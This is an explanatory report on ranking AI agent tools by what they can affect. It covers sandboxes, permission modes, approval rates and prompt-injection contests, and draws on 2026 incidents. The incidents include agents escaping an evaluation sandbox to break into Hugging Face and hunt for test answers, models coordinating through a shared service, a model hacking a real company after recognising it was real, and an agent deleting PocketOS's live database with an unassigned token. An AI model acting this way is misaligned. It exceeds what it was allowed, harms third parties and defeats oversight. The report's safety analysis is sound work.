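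Something similar happened with three other Australian bodies whose websites OpenAI's models had visited. Marles at first called those visits "entirely normal". Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If the breaches were as unsophisticated as he said, other agents with similar access could probably have done the same.

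*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation lab Transluce, reports that on 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's site for civil rights data. The requests included one basic hacking attempt, which failed. The researchers found no sign that the agents had reached anything non-public, and the department said it had seen no effect on its website or databases.

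The agents were apparently trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well AI systems find information on the web. The question asks which of four US states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted the question. The tag suggests that OpenAI was involved, but tags are easy to add, and the company said in late September that it was still investigating. The requests passed through a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand, so the agents could at least operate a public website. Cable and colleagues did not have the agents' own records and could not tell what some of the queries were for.

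Reports disagree about whether the Education Department incident involved developer keys, which are credentials that let a program query a data service. Condon (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found such keys in that case. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relays *New York Times* reporting, instead connects the credentials with the Census Bureau. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* does the same and explicitly separates the cases. The Census Bureau version is better supported. In that case, an agent used credentials it had found online to retrieve data that was already public.

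Searching for information can also lead an agent to take actions other than reading. In its account of the Transluce findings, TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) mentions an agent that allegedly set up a temporary email address and tried to register for a key at another statistics agency under the name "OpenAI Research". The agent was only trying to read some data, but to get access it had to fill in a form and claim an identity.

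Read-only requests can also make a website slow or unreachable through sheer volume, without changing any of its records. MDN says that a safe request creates no unnecessary load for the server, which is reasonable for one request but less reasonable for 200,000. In *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations whose websites its models may have affected, including cases where the models might have made a service less available.

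OpenAI's agents also read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to SEC data or systems, so the agents' activity on the SEC's own systems looks like ordinary reading.

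The agents then posted some of the material elsewhere on the internet, which according to Condon went beyond their instructions. Hindustan Times reported that they shared it on an online forum. Posting changes the forum, so the agents must have had some way to write to an outside website. The reports give no details of the tool, the forum or the agents' reason for posting. The posts revealed no secrets because the information was public, but posting material from a user's private files would have caused a data breach.

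### The lowest tier

The lowest tier should contain search over a fixed collection that someone has checked, in a system with no other way to send data out. Search over a provider's index belongs slightly higher. Its pages are untrusted, but the query goes only to the provider and cannot change the indexed sites. Live requests to any address belong higher still, and calling them "read-only" is misleading. This ranking assumes that the user is entitled to see everything in the collection. A database of customer records needs its own protection, which is why Noyan rated permission to read one as high risk.

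An obvious objection is that hardly any searches affect anything. Millions of people look up train times every day without harming a server. OpenAI likewise says that most of the activity it has reviewed involved routine research tasks, such as answering questions from public web pages. This is the company's own account, and its review, which goes back to November 2025, is unfinished, but the account is plausible. The agents in the Medicare case also lacked safeguards that ordinary users' agents have.

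This is a good argument against requiring approval every time an agent opens a page, but a weaker one for putting live requests in the lowest tier. The tiers rank tools by what they can affect, and what a live request can affect depends partly on a server the operator has never inspected. OpenAI's link check suggests a way to handle both concerns. An agent can open an address without approval if a crawler has already recorded it, which covers most lookups, but a person must approve unfamiliar addresses. An operator could put requests for recorded addresses in the same tier as the provider's index and requests for unfamiliar ones in a higher tier, even though the same tool makes both.

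## Code execution in a sandbox

A code interpreter belongs in the second of the five tiers only if its effects stay inside the sandbox. This depends on how the operator has configured the sandbox and whether it can contain the particular model running code in it.

### Inside a hosted interpreter

Developers can rent a ready-made sandbox from the company that supplies the model. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude writes a program, saves it as a file and runs it with a typed command, all on Anthropic's servers. Claude then receives the output and any error messages, so it can correct the program and try again.

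The program runs in a container, a closed-off part of a server with its own files and processes. Anthropic's containers run Linux and have one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space. *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's guide to its equivalent tool, describes the container as a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

The developer uploads the files the task needs. Anthropic's tool limits the program to a single workspace directory and returns only the files that the program saves to a designated output folder. OpenAI's tool automatically copies every file in the model's input into the container, even a contract that the user attached only for reference.

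A network rule determines which outside machines the program may contact, and Anthropic's tool allows none. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a sandbox must restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with free network access could send out private files, and one that can alter system files could give itself network access.

Code can also use any password or key that it can read. OpenAI therefore advises developers who use its hosted sandboxes to keep secrets in a separate vault outside the sandbox. In cloud sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, a proxy server adds the key to a request after it leaves the virtual machine. The agent can't leak the key, but it can still do whatever the key allows. Adding a key also loosens the network rule, because the agent can then usually reach the website that the key is for, even if the network setting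 would block it.

Sandboxes differ in what they keep between runs. Anthropic's tool starts a new container for each request unless the developer asks to reuse an earlier one, which lasts up to 30 days. OpenAI's Code Interpreter discards a container's data after 20 minutes without use. Reuse is convenient, but if a hidden instruction makes the model save a harmful script, the script will still be there in later runs in the same container.

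### One interpreter, four set-ups

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of train times, hotel prices and two travellers' passport numbers, and asks for the cheapest trip. The four set-ups below use the same model, interpreter and spreadsheet, and differ only in the network rule and the credentials.

| Set-up | What the program can affect outside the sandbox | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Nothing directly; it returns text and files to the user | Sandboxed code execution |
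| Approved list of sites | Whatever those sites let a visitor do | Live requests, or higher if the sites accept uploads |
| Open internet | Any public server, form or forum | External messages |
| Open internet with credentials | The user's accounts, and any money those accounts can spend | Up to payments |

The sealed program can find the cheapest combination in the spreadsheet, but not whether the hotel still has a room.

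If the program can reach only an approved list of sites, what it can do depends on which sites are listed. If the operator allows only a railway's timetable site, the program can look up Friday's trains, much like a search tool that makes live requests. A list that includes GitHub is much less restrictive, because anyone can publish code there and the program might download and run something a stranger wrote.

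Open internet access lets the program send the passport numbers to any server, fill in the hotel's contact form, or try to register a free email account and write to people from it. The system can then send messages even though the operator never gave it an email tool.

If the sandbox also has access to the user's email and a stored payment card, the program can write to a colleague in the user's name and buy a non-refundable ticket.

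A list of tools could show "code execution" in all four cases. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, a single setting determines whether network access is disabled, restricted or enabled. Changing it from "disabled" to "enabled" moves the system from the second tier to the fourth.

Data can still leave a sandbox that has no network access through the model's other tools. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, a help page for its chat apps, claims that switching off network access eliminates the risk of code leaking data "entirely". But the same page notes that MCP connections keep working whatever the network setting. If the user has connected an email account that the model can send from, the model can read the program's output and email it to someone.

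### Default network settings

Many users never change the default settings, so these often determine which set-up they have. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex, the company's programming agent, has no internet access by default when it runs in the cloud, because of "elevated security and safety risks". Setup scripts run first, with full internet access, and the agent starts once they finish. The table gives the defaults in the two companies' documentation.

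| Product | Default network access for the agent's code | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | None | 9 May 2026 |
| OpenAI-hosted sandboxes | Open internet | 26 October 2026 |
| Claude API code execution | None | 15 November 2026 |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Package registries and other approved sites | 22 November 2026 |
| Claude apps, individual plans | Package registries and other approved sites | 23 November 2026 |
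| Claude apps, new Enterprise customers | None | 23 November 2026 |

A package registry is a site from which programs download ready-made software components.

OpenAI's two cloud products have opposite defaults for network access, although both run a model's code on a rented Linux machine. Codex also keeps the network off when it runs on a user's own computer, unless the user turns it on. Developers who create containers directly can choose between no network access and access limited to an approved list, as described in OpenAI's *Containers*.

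Anthropic's help page gives two conflicting defaults for network access on the Team plan for small organisations. One passage lists no access, and another lists access to package registries. An administrator has to check the settings to find out which tier the company's system is in.

A list of "approved sites" can also be broad. OpenAI's preset list of common software sources for Codex has about 70 domains, including GitHub, google.com and microsoft.com. Developers can restrict Codex to GET and other safe HTTP methods, but data can still leak through the web addresses it requests. OpenAI warns that a bug report on GitHub may contain a hidden instruction that makes Codex send code to an attacker.

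### What a sealed interpreter adds and costs

A language model without tools does arithmetic by predicting text, which is unreliable for long calculations, while a correct program gives the exact answer every time. When OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that the model scored 92.7% without tools on that year's AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, and 99.5% with a Python interpreter. The competition's two papers have 30 questions in total, so the gain is about two more correct answers. None of the questions require the internet. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which suits programs that test many candidates, so the gain could be quite different on other kinds of problem.

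An interpreter also lets the model do things that are hard in text alone, such as processing a large spreadsheet, drawing a graph, or zooming in on part of a photograph.

The main drawback of sealing is that the program can't get anything it didn't start with. In Anthropic's sealed tool, Claude can use only the libraries installed in advance, and in the Paris example it would have only the prices the user had uploaded. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is "most powerful with network access enabled". It advises cautious organisations to begin with the network off, then allow package registries, and add specific sites only as they need them.

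Developers can avoid part of this drawback by installing software before the agent starts, as Codex does. This works well if they know in advance what the task will need, but it doesn't help an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another library or today's exchange rate.

### Two test environments that failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an internal OpenAI service that fetched them from the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

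OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. An OpenAI team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance.

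The sandboxes also failed to keep the agents apart. Agents that were supposed to work alone used the package service as a shared message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, were involved between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to OpenAI, its scoring program never made the check that worried them, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

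This environment was nominally a strict version of the approved-list set-up, since the only outside service it allowed was package installation. But the agents actually had access to the open internet, and credentials they found gave them access to other people's accounts. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. It might have stopped a weaker model from getting out, but a highly capable research prototype carried out most of the attack, running with reduced safeguards and a very large amount of computing time.

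Nine days later, Anthropic reported a simpler failure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to a total of three organisations. The test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Claude initially took the real systems for part of the exercise because its prompt described a simulation with no internet access.

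In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

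The Mythos 5 case also shows that the third set-up can turn into something close to the fourth. The model created its own email and registry accounts to publish the package. It then used credentials taken from a security company to get further into that company's systems.

Checking the network connection before the first run would probably have revealed the problem in Anthropic's case. Anthropic lists this check, along with monitoring the tests as they ran, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. In OpenAI's case, the same check would have found nothing wrong, because the sandbox did block direct access. The way out was discovered only when a capable model attacked a service that the sandbox intentionally allowed. A system's tier therefore depends on its actual configuration and on how well its isolation contains the model.

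Both companies were running hacking tests without the safeguards they use in public products, so these cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary code interpreter will cause harm. Even among the runs Anthropic reviewed, only about one in 23,500 led to a break-in. But a low rate of harm does not lower the tier, just as it does not for live web requests. A sandbox has also failed outside hacking tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which led the company to pause training.

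### Stronger isolation and independent layers

Better engineering can restore much of the boundary. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for hard limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment, instead of relying only on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards. The company revised its designs after failures, including some in which traffic used routes it had deliberately left open.

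A second barrier helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two barriers fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together in 1/100 × 1/100, or one run in 10,000. Now suppose that both barriers also rely on a shared service, and that a flaw in this service defeats both in one run out of 1,000. The combined risk rises to about 11 runs in 10,000, and strengthening either barrier will hardly reduce it. The package service at OpenAI was a real shared weakness of this kind, since agents in many separate sandboxes could reach it.

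OpenAI's new controls are meant to ensure that breaking into one service does not by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. The company has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It now monitors the activity of its most capable models for signs of unauthorised access, and staff are expected to halt the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

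OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, because monitoring can work even when the sandbox has an unknown flaw. But for the investigation, the company improved its monitoring techniques using what it had learned from the incident, so the result may overstate how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack.

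The Straits Times reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing the flaws that its test agents had found in the rebuilt environments. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified this.

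The case for a firm boundary is strongest for a simple sealed interpreter, such as one that opens the Paris spreadsheet in a new container with no package service or connected accounts, because the model has little to attack. Research environments are harder to seal because each service that makes them more useful is another possible way out. An operator who records a system's tier should also record who tested the isolation, when, and with which model. The operator should repeat the test before running a more capable model in the same sandbox.

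## Control of files, browsers and whole computers

The third tier combines three very different kinds of access. An operator can let a system write in one project folder, use a browser in which the user is logged in to accounts, or control a whole computer. A mistake in the folder usually takes up a few minutes of the user's time, but a company can lose its customer records if the system makes a mistake in a live account.

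### Folder, browser and computer

Suppose the user keeps a folder for the Paris trip with an itinerary, a budget and a small program that compares prices. A system that can write only in that folder can ruin these files but can't change anything else on the disk. Coding agents, which write and run programs for a developer, often have this limit, but it holds only if a sandbox also applies it to the commands they run.

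A logged-in browser gives an AI system access to records on other companies' computers. The system can move a meeting in a shared calendar, cancel a hotel booking or delete a file from online storage, because each site treats the system's clicks as the user's own. On many sites, it can also send messages and spend money.

An agent that controls a whole computer looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. It can open folders and the browser, as well as the system settings, a connected backup drive and any other program on the machine.

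| Grant | What it can change | What may restore the old state | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project folder | Files in that folder | Version control or a saved copy | Work that nobody had saved |
| Browser with logged-in accounts | Whatever the user may change on each site | The site's own history or trash, if it has one | Cancelled bookings, and anything other people have already acted on |
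| Whole computer | Files, settings and programs, plus those accounts | A disk snapshot or a backup stored elsewhere | Anything the computer has sent to other machines |

Version control software such as Git records versions of a folder that the user can return to. Git keeps only what someone has deliberately recorded, or committed, so an agent that discards uncommitted work may destroy the only copy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to Codex, therefore advises developers to commit often. When Codex starts, it recommends letting the agent write to the folder if it is under version control, and read-only access if it isn't. Codex also makes Git's own records read-only by default, so the agent can't damage the history the user would need to undo its work.

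Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and keeps file copies for the latest 100, so the user can rewind the agent's edits. Anthropic warns that checkpoints cover only changes Claude makes with its file-editing tools. If Claude deletes a file with a shell command, rewinding doesn't bring it back. One of Claude Code's modes lets the agent run delete commands inside the project folder without asking, so a user in that mode still needs Git.

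A snapshot records a whole disk at one moment, and a backup is a separate copy. Either can be used to restore a computer after a bad command, though the user loses any changes made since it was created. They can't recover a cancelled hotel booking if someone else has since taken the room, and a backup doesn't help if the agent can delete it too.

### Permission modes in Codex and Claude Code

Codex has two separate settings. The sandbox mode limits what the agent's commands can do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Claude Code also separates the two, but the named modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* mainly determine when the agent must ask. The table combines OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 with Anthropic's from September and November.

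| Mode | What runs without asking | What needs a person's approval by default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex: read-only | Reading files | Edits, commands, network access |
| Codex: workspace-write | Reading, and edits and routine commands in the project folder | Edits outside the folder, network access |
| Codex: full access | Everything | Nothing |
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading files | Most edits, commands and network requests |
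| Claude Code: acceptEdits | Reading, edits and common file commands in the project folder | Most other commands, changes elsewhere |
| Claude Code: plan | Reading, and commands that an automatic check approves | The plan, before any edits |
| Claude Code: auto | Whatever passes an automatic check | Actions the user has listed, or any action after repeated blocks |
| Claude Code: dontAsk | Reading and tools approved in advance | Nothing, because Claude Code refuses the rest |
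| Claude Code: bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | A few cases, such as deleting the home directory |

Codex's full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI's internal settings for Codex don't allow this mode, permitting only the read-only and workspace-write modes.

Codex also asks before calling an outside tool that its publisher has labelled destructive, even if the publisher has also labelled it read-only. This resolves the contradiction cautiously, but a publisher can still avoid this check by leaving out the destructive label.

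In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow an action. Reading files and editing the project folder mostly skip this review. By default, Anthropic has the classifier block actions such as changes to live databases and shared infrastructure, mass deletion of cloud storage, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

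A user can also tell Claude "don't push", meaning not to upload code to a shared repository. The classifier treats this as a reason to block such uploads. But it rereads the conversation at every check, so the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A written deny rule doesn't have this weakness because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code itself enforces such rules instead of relying on the model to follow them.

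Auto mode is now the default for most new Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Codex has a similar option, which OpenAI calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The swap changes the system's autonomy but not what the system can affect.

### How well approvals work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also accept 97 requests out of 100 if 97 were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem willing to refuse when they get one substantial decision instead of a stream of small ones.

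Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and almost half of active users of the terminal version have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow practically any program.

To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

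The testers worked in a test environment, where a wrong click could not destroy anything of their own. Developers would probably pay more attention to a command that would delete their own company's records, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for real work. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the low stakes, since those did not change during the session.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent did something the user hadn't explicitly requested that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often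 such actions occur in ordinary sessions.

The classifier can mistakenly block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through. To balance these errors, auto mode first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, then applies more careful reasoning to whatever that check flagged. Anthropic measured both kinds of error before releasing the feature widely.

| Test set | Size | Error | Quick check alone | Both steps |
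|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases where Claude went too far | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes almost all the needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure matters most because it comes from real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions while trying to help. It is also the least certain figure because it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

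In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR", referring to a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the project's shared history, the classifier counted the vague request as approval. More careful wording of the classifier's instructions didn't fix this without creating other problems.

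If an agent took 10,000 actions that needed review and ten of them were dangerous, then at the measured rates auto mode would interrupt about 40 harmless actions and let one or two dangerous ones through. People as inattentive as the testers would let through eight or nine dangerous ones. Automatic review is therefore better than approving requests out of habit, but Anthropic concedes that it can be worse than a person who reads each request carefully, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

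All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and wanted to justify its new default. Still, it published the unflattering 17%, and part of the later testing was external. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Nobody has yet published an independent replication of the experiment with the testers.

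### A contest between attackers and agents

Approvals are meant to catch both an agent's own mistakes and actions that an outsider has planted through prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan, working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers, tested prompt injection in a public competition in late 2025. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

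*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary task while an attacker controls one piece of the material it reads, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. The attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful but related to the task. An agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, or a coding agent might insert a backdoor into the software it is fixing. Most scenarios also require the agent to conceal the harmful action in its final reply.

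| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attempts that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% |

The scenario counts include four from a trial round that the final results leave out.

Attacks succeeded less often overall against agents that operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard than against agents that called specific tools, so success rates do not rise with the tier. Two models showed the opposite pattern. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts, while attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 1.1% and 0.6%.

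This is weak evidence that controlling a computer is safer than calling tools. The tool-use agents worked in finance, healthcare, online shopping and home automation, so many of their tools belong in high tiers. The computer-use scenarios also left out three models that can't process images, all of them open-weight models, which were generally easier to hijack. Finally, the competition measured how often attacks worked, not how much damage they would have done. A 2.5% chance of deleting a customer database is a much bigger problem than the same chance of making a bad edit in a folder.

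Attackers saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, even against the strongest models. At the overall success rate of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker would need about 200 attempts for one success, which is not many if an agent reads thousands of emails.

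The concealment requirement also affects how soon a change is undone. Git can remove a bad edit within seconds, but only after someone notices it. If the agent reports that it fixed the bug and doesn't mention the backdoor, the edit may stay in the folder until a developer reviews or publishes the code.

Newer models resist attacks better, though unevenly. In July 2026, at Anthropic's request, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against the latest versions of Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, and with all checks off the average success rate was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. In this test, the choice of model made more difference than the permission mode. Attacks on the OpenAI models also succeeded more often when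 the models worked in a browser through screenshots. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its reviewer and that the test left out both companies' own browser safeguards.

Gray Swan has since repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the scenarios now include data destruction and unintended payments.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

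One of the most widely discussed deletions of 2026 involved no attacker. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. On 24 April, it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, which hosted them.

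The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. IT Services Circle's *How an AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Database in 9 Seconds* reports that it had a problem with a credential, searched the project's files and found a Railway access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. The token could do far more than that. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the token's broad permissions extended from the test system to the live one. Railway required no confirmation for the deletion and stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, so the deletion erased both.

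The agent could delete the database because the token gave whoever held it write access to PocketOS's live storage. Permission to edit the project folder would not have been enough by itself. It mattered only because the agent could read the file containing the token and send requests to Railway. PocketOS never meant to let the agent delete live data, but the agent's access still allowed it.

Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model. He had an obvious interest in doing so, since he had chosen the agent and his company had stored the token, but he is largely right. Even with the same model and the same mistake, a token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious. But the agent was also wrong to use a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Anthropic lists the same behaviour among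 the internal incidents that auto mode is meant to block.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. The loss may not have been permanent. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped to restore data after he joined the public discussion, though it also reports that a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks. Either way, PocketOS could not undo the change on its own and depended on a supplier's help while its customers went without the records they needed to run their businesses.

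### Live and shared systems

The more important distinction is between writing to something the operator can restore alone and writing to a live system that other people rely on. If the agent had deleted the test copy, it would have been the same kind of action, with much the same command, but PocketOS could have made another copy. Claude Code makes a similar distinction by default, since most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier but changes to live databases do not.

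NIST's access grid doesn't capture this boundary. It places a coding agent in a trusted repository below computer use because the agent reads material that someone has checked. PocketOS's repository may well have been trustworthy in that sense. The danger came from what the agent could write to, which the grid's "trusted" label doesn't cover. Participants in the workshop behind the grid also suggested asking whether a tool's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. Those questions would have distinguished the test copy from the live database.

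Writing to a folder can also change a live website. Some companies publish a website automatically whenever someone uploads a change to a particular branch, or line of work, in the repository. Claude Code normally lets the agent upload to the repository it is working in, but the classifier separately checks any upload to a branch with a name such as "production". A branch's name doesn't reliably show whether it feeds a live site, so an operator who knows that a folder does should treat writing to it as writing to the site.

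An agent can also do permanent harm to data that is neither live nor shared, for example by deleting a user's only copy of ten years of family photographs. A rule based only on shared systems would miss this case. A better test would be whether the operator can restore the earlier state without anyone else's help and before other people or programs act on the change.

By this test, writing in a project folder with Git and no stray credentials ranks only slightly above sandboxed code execution. A logged-in browser ranks higher, and how much higher depends on which accounts it is logged in to. Control of a whole computer ranks at least as high as the most powerful account on it, unless the computer is an empty virtual machine that the operator can reset. A coding agent that can use a token for live storage ranks near the top of the tier, even if its only listed tools are files and a terminal.

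## Messages and payments

The five-tier order puts payments above messages. Yet before switching on a payment tool, an operator can often calculate the most money it could lose, while nobody can make a similar calculation for an email account.

### What a message can set in motion

The file changes exactly as specified when the Paris system edits the itinerary, but a message to the hotel leaves a clerk to decide what happens next. Whatever the clerk does in response falls within the system's authority. The system could even email a colleague with a company card and persuade her to pay for the whole trip.

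Recipients are more or less willing to act on a message depending partly on who they think wrote it. An email from the user's address looks like the user wrote it, even if the user has never seen it. A system that can open new accounts can also write as an invented person, or as several who seem to agree with each other.

Some recipients are AI agents. If the hotel uses one to answer its mail, a request for late check-in may go from one agent to another without a person reading it. An attacker who hijacks the user's agent could hide instructions to the hotel's agent in such a message.

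### Drafts, approved contacts and strangers

Operators can grant messaging access in three grades.

| Access | Who can receive a message | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts for approval | Only the people to whom the user sends the draft | The user sends a misleading draft without reading it closely |
| Approved contacts | People on a list | A listed person acts on a bad message or passes it on |
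| Anyone | Any address, web form or forum | Contact with strangers, false identities, instructions to other agents |

Limiting an agent to drafting messages protects people only if the user reads each draft. Someone who approves 50 emails in a row may be no more careful than Anthropic's paid testers, who let most of the dangerous commands through.

With an approved list, software outside the model checks each address against the list before sending a message. If the list contains only the hotel and one colleague, a hidden instruction in a web page might still get the model to email the travellers' passport numbers, but only to those two recipients. The check has to cover every tool that sends messages, including the calendar, because the calendar emails invitations to guests. The list should also name individual people, since a single mailing-list address could reach a whole company.

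Some useful tasks, such as asking ten small hotels for a quote, need wider access. The operator could let the system write freely to people on the list and require the user's approval for the first message to anyone new. This keeps approval requests few enough that the user might read them.

### AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned what agents might do with unrestricted access to people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had connected the agents to the live internet so they could download software, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

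In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate is a poor guide to other settings, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

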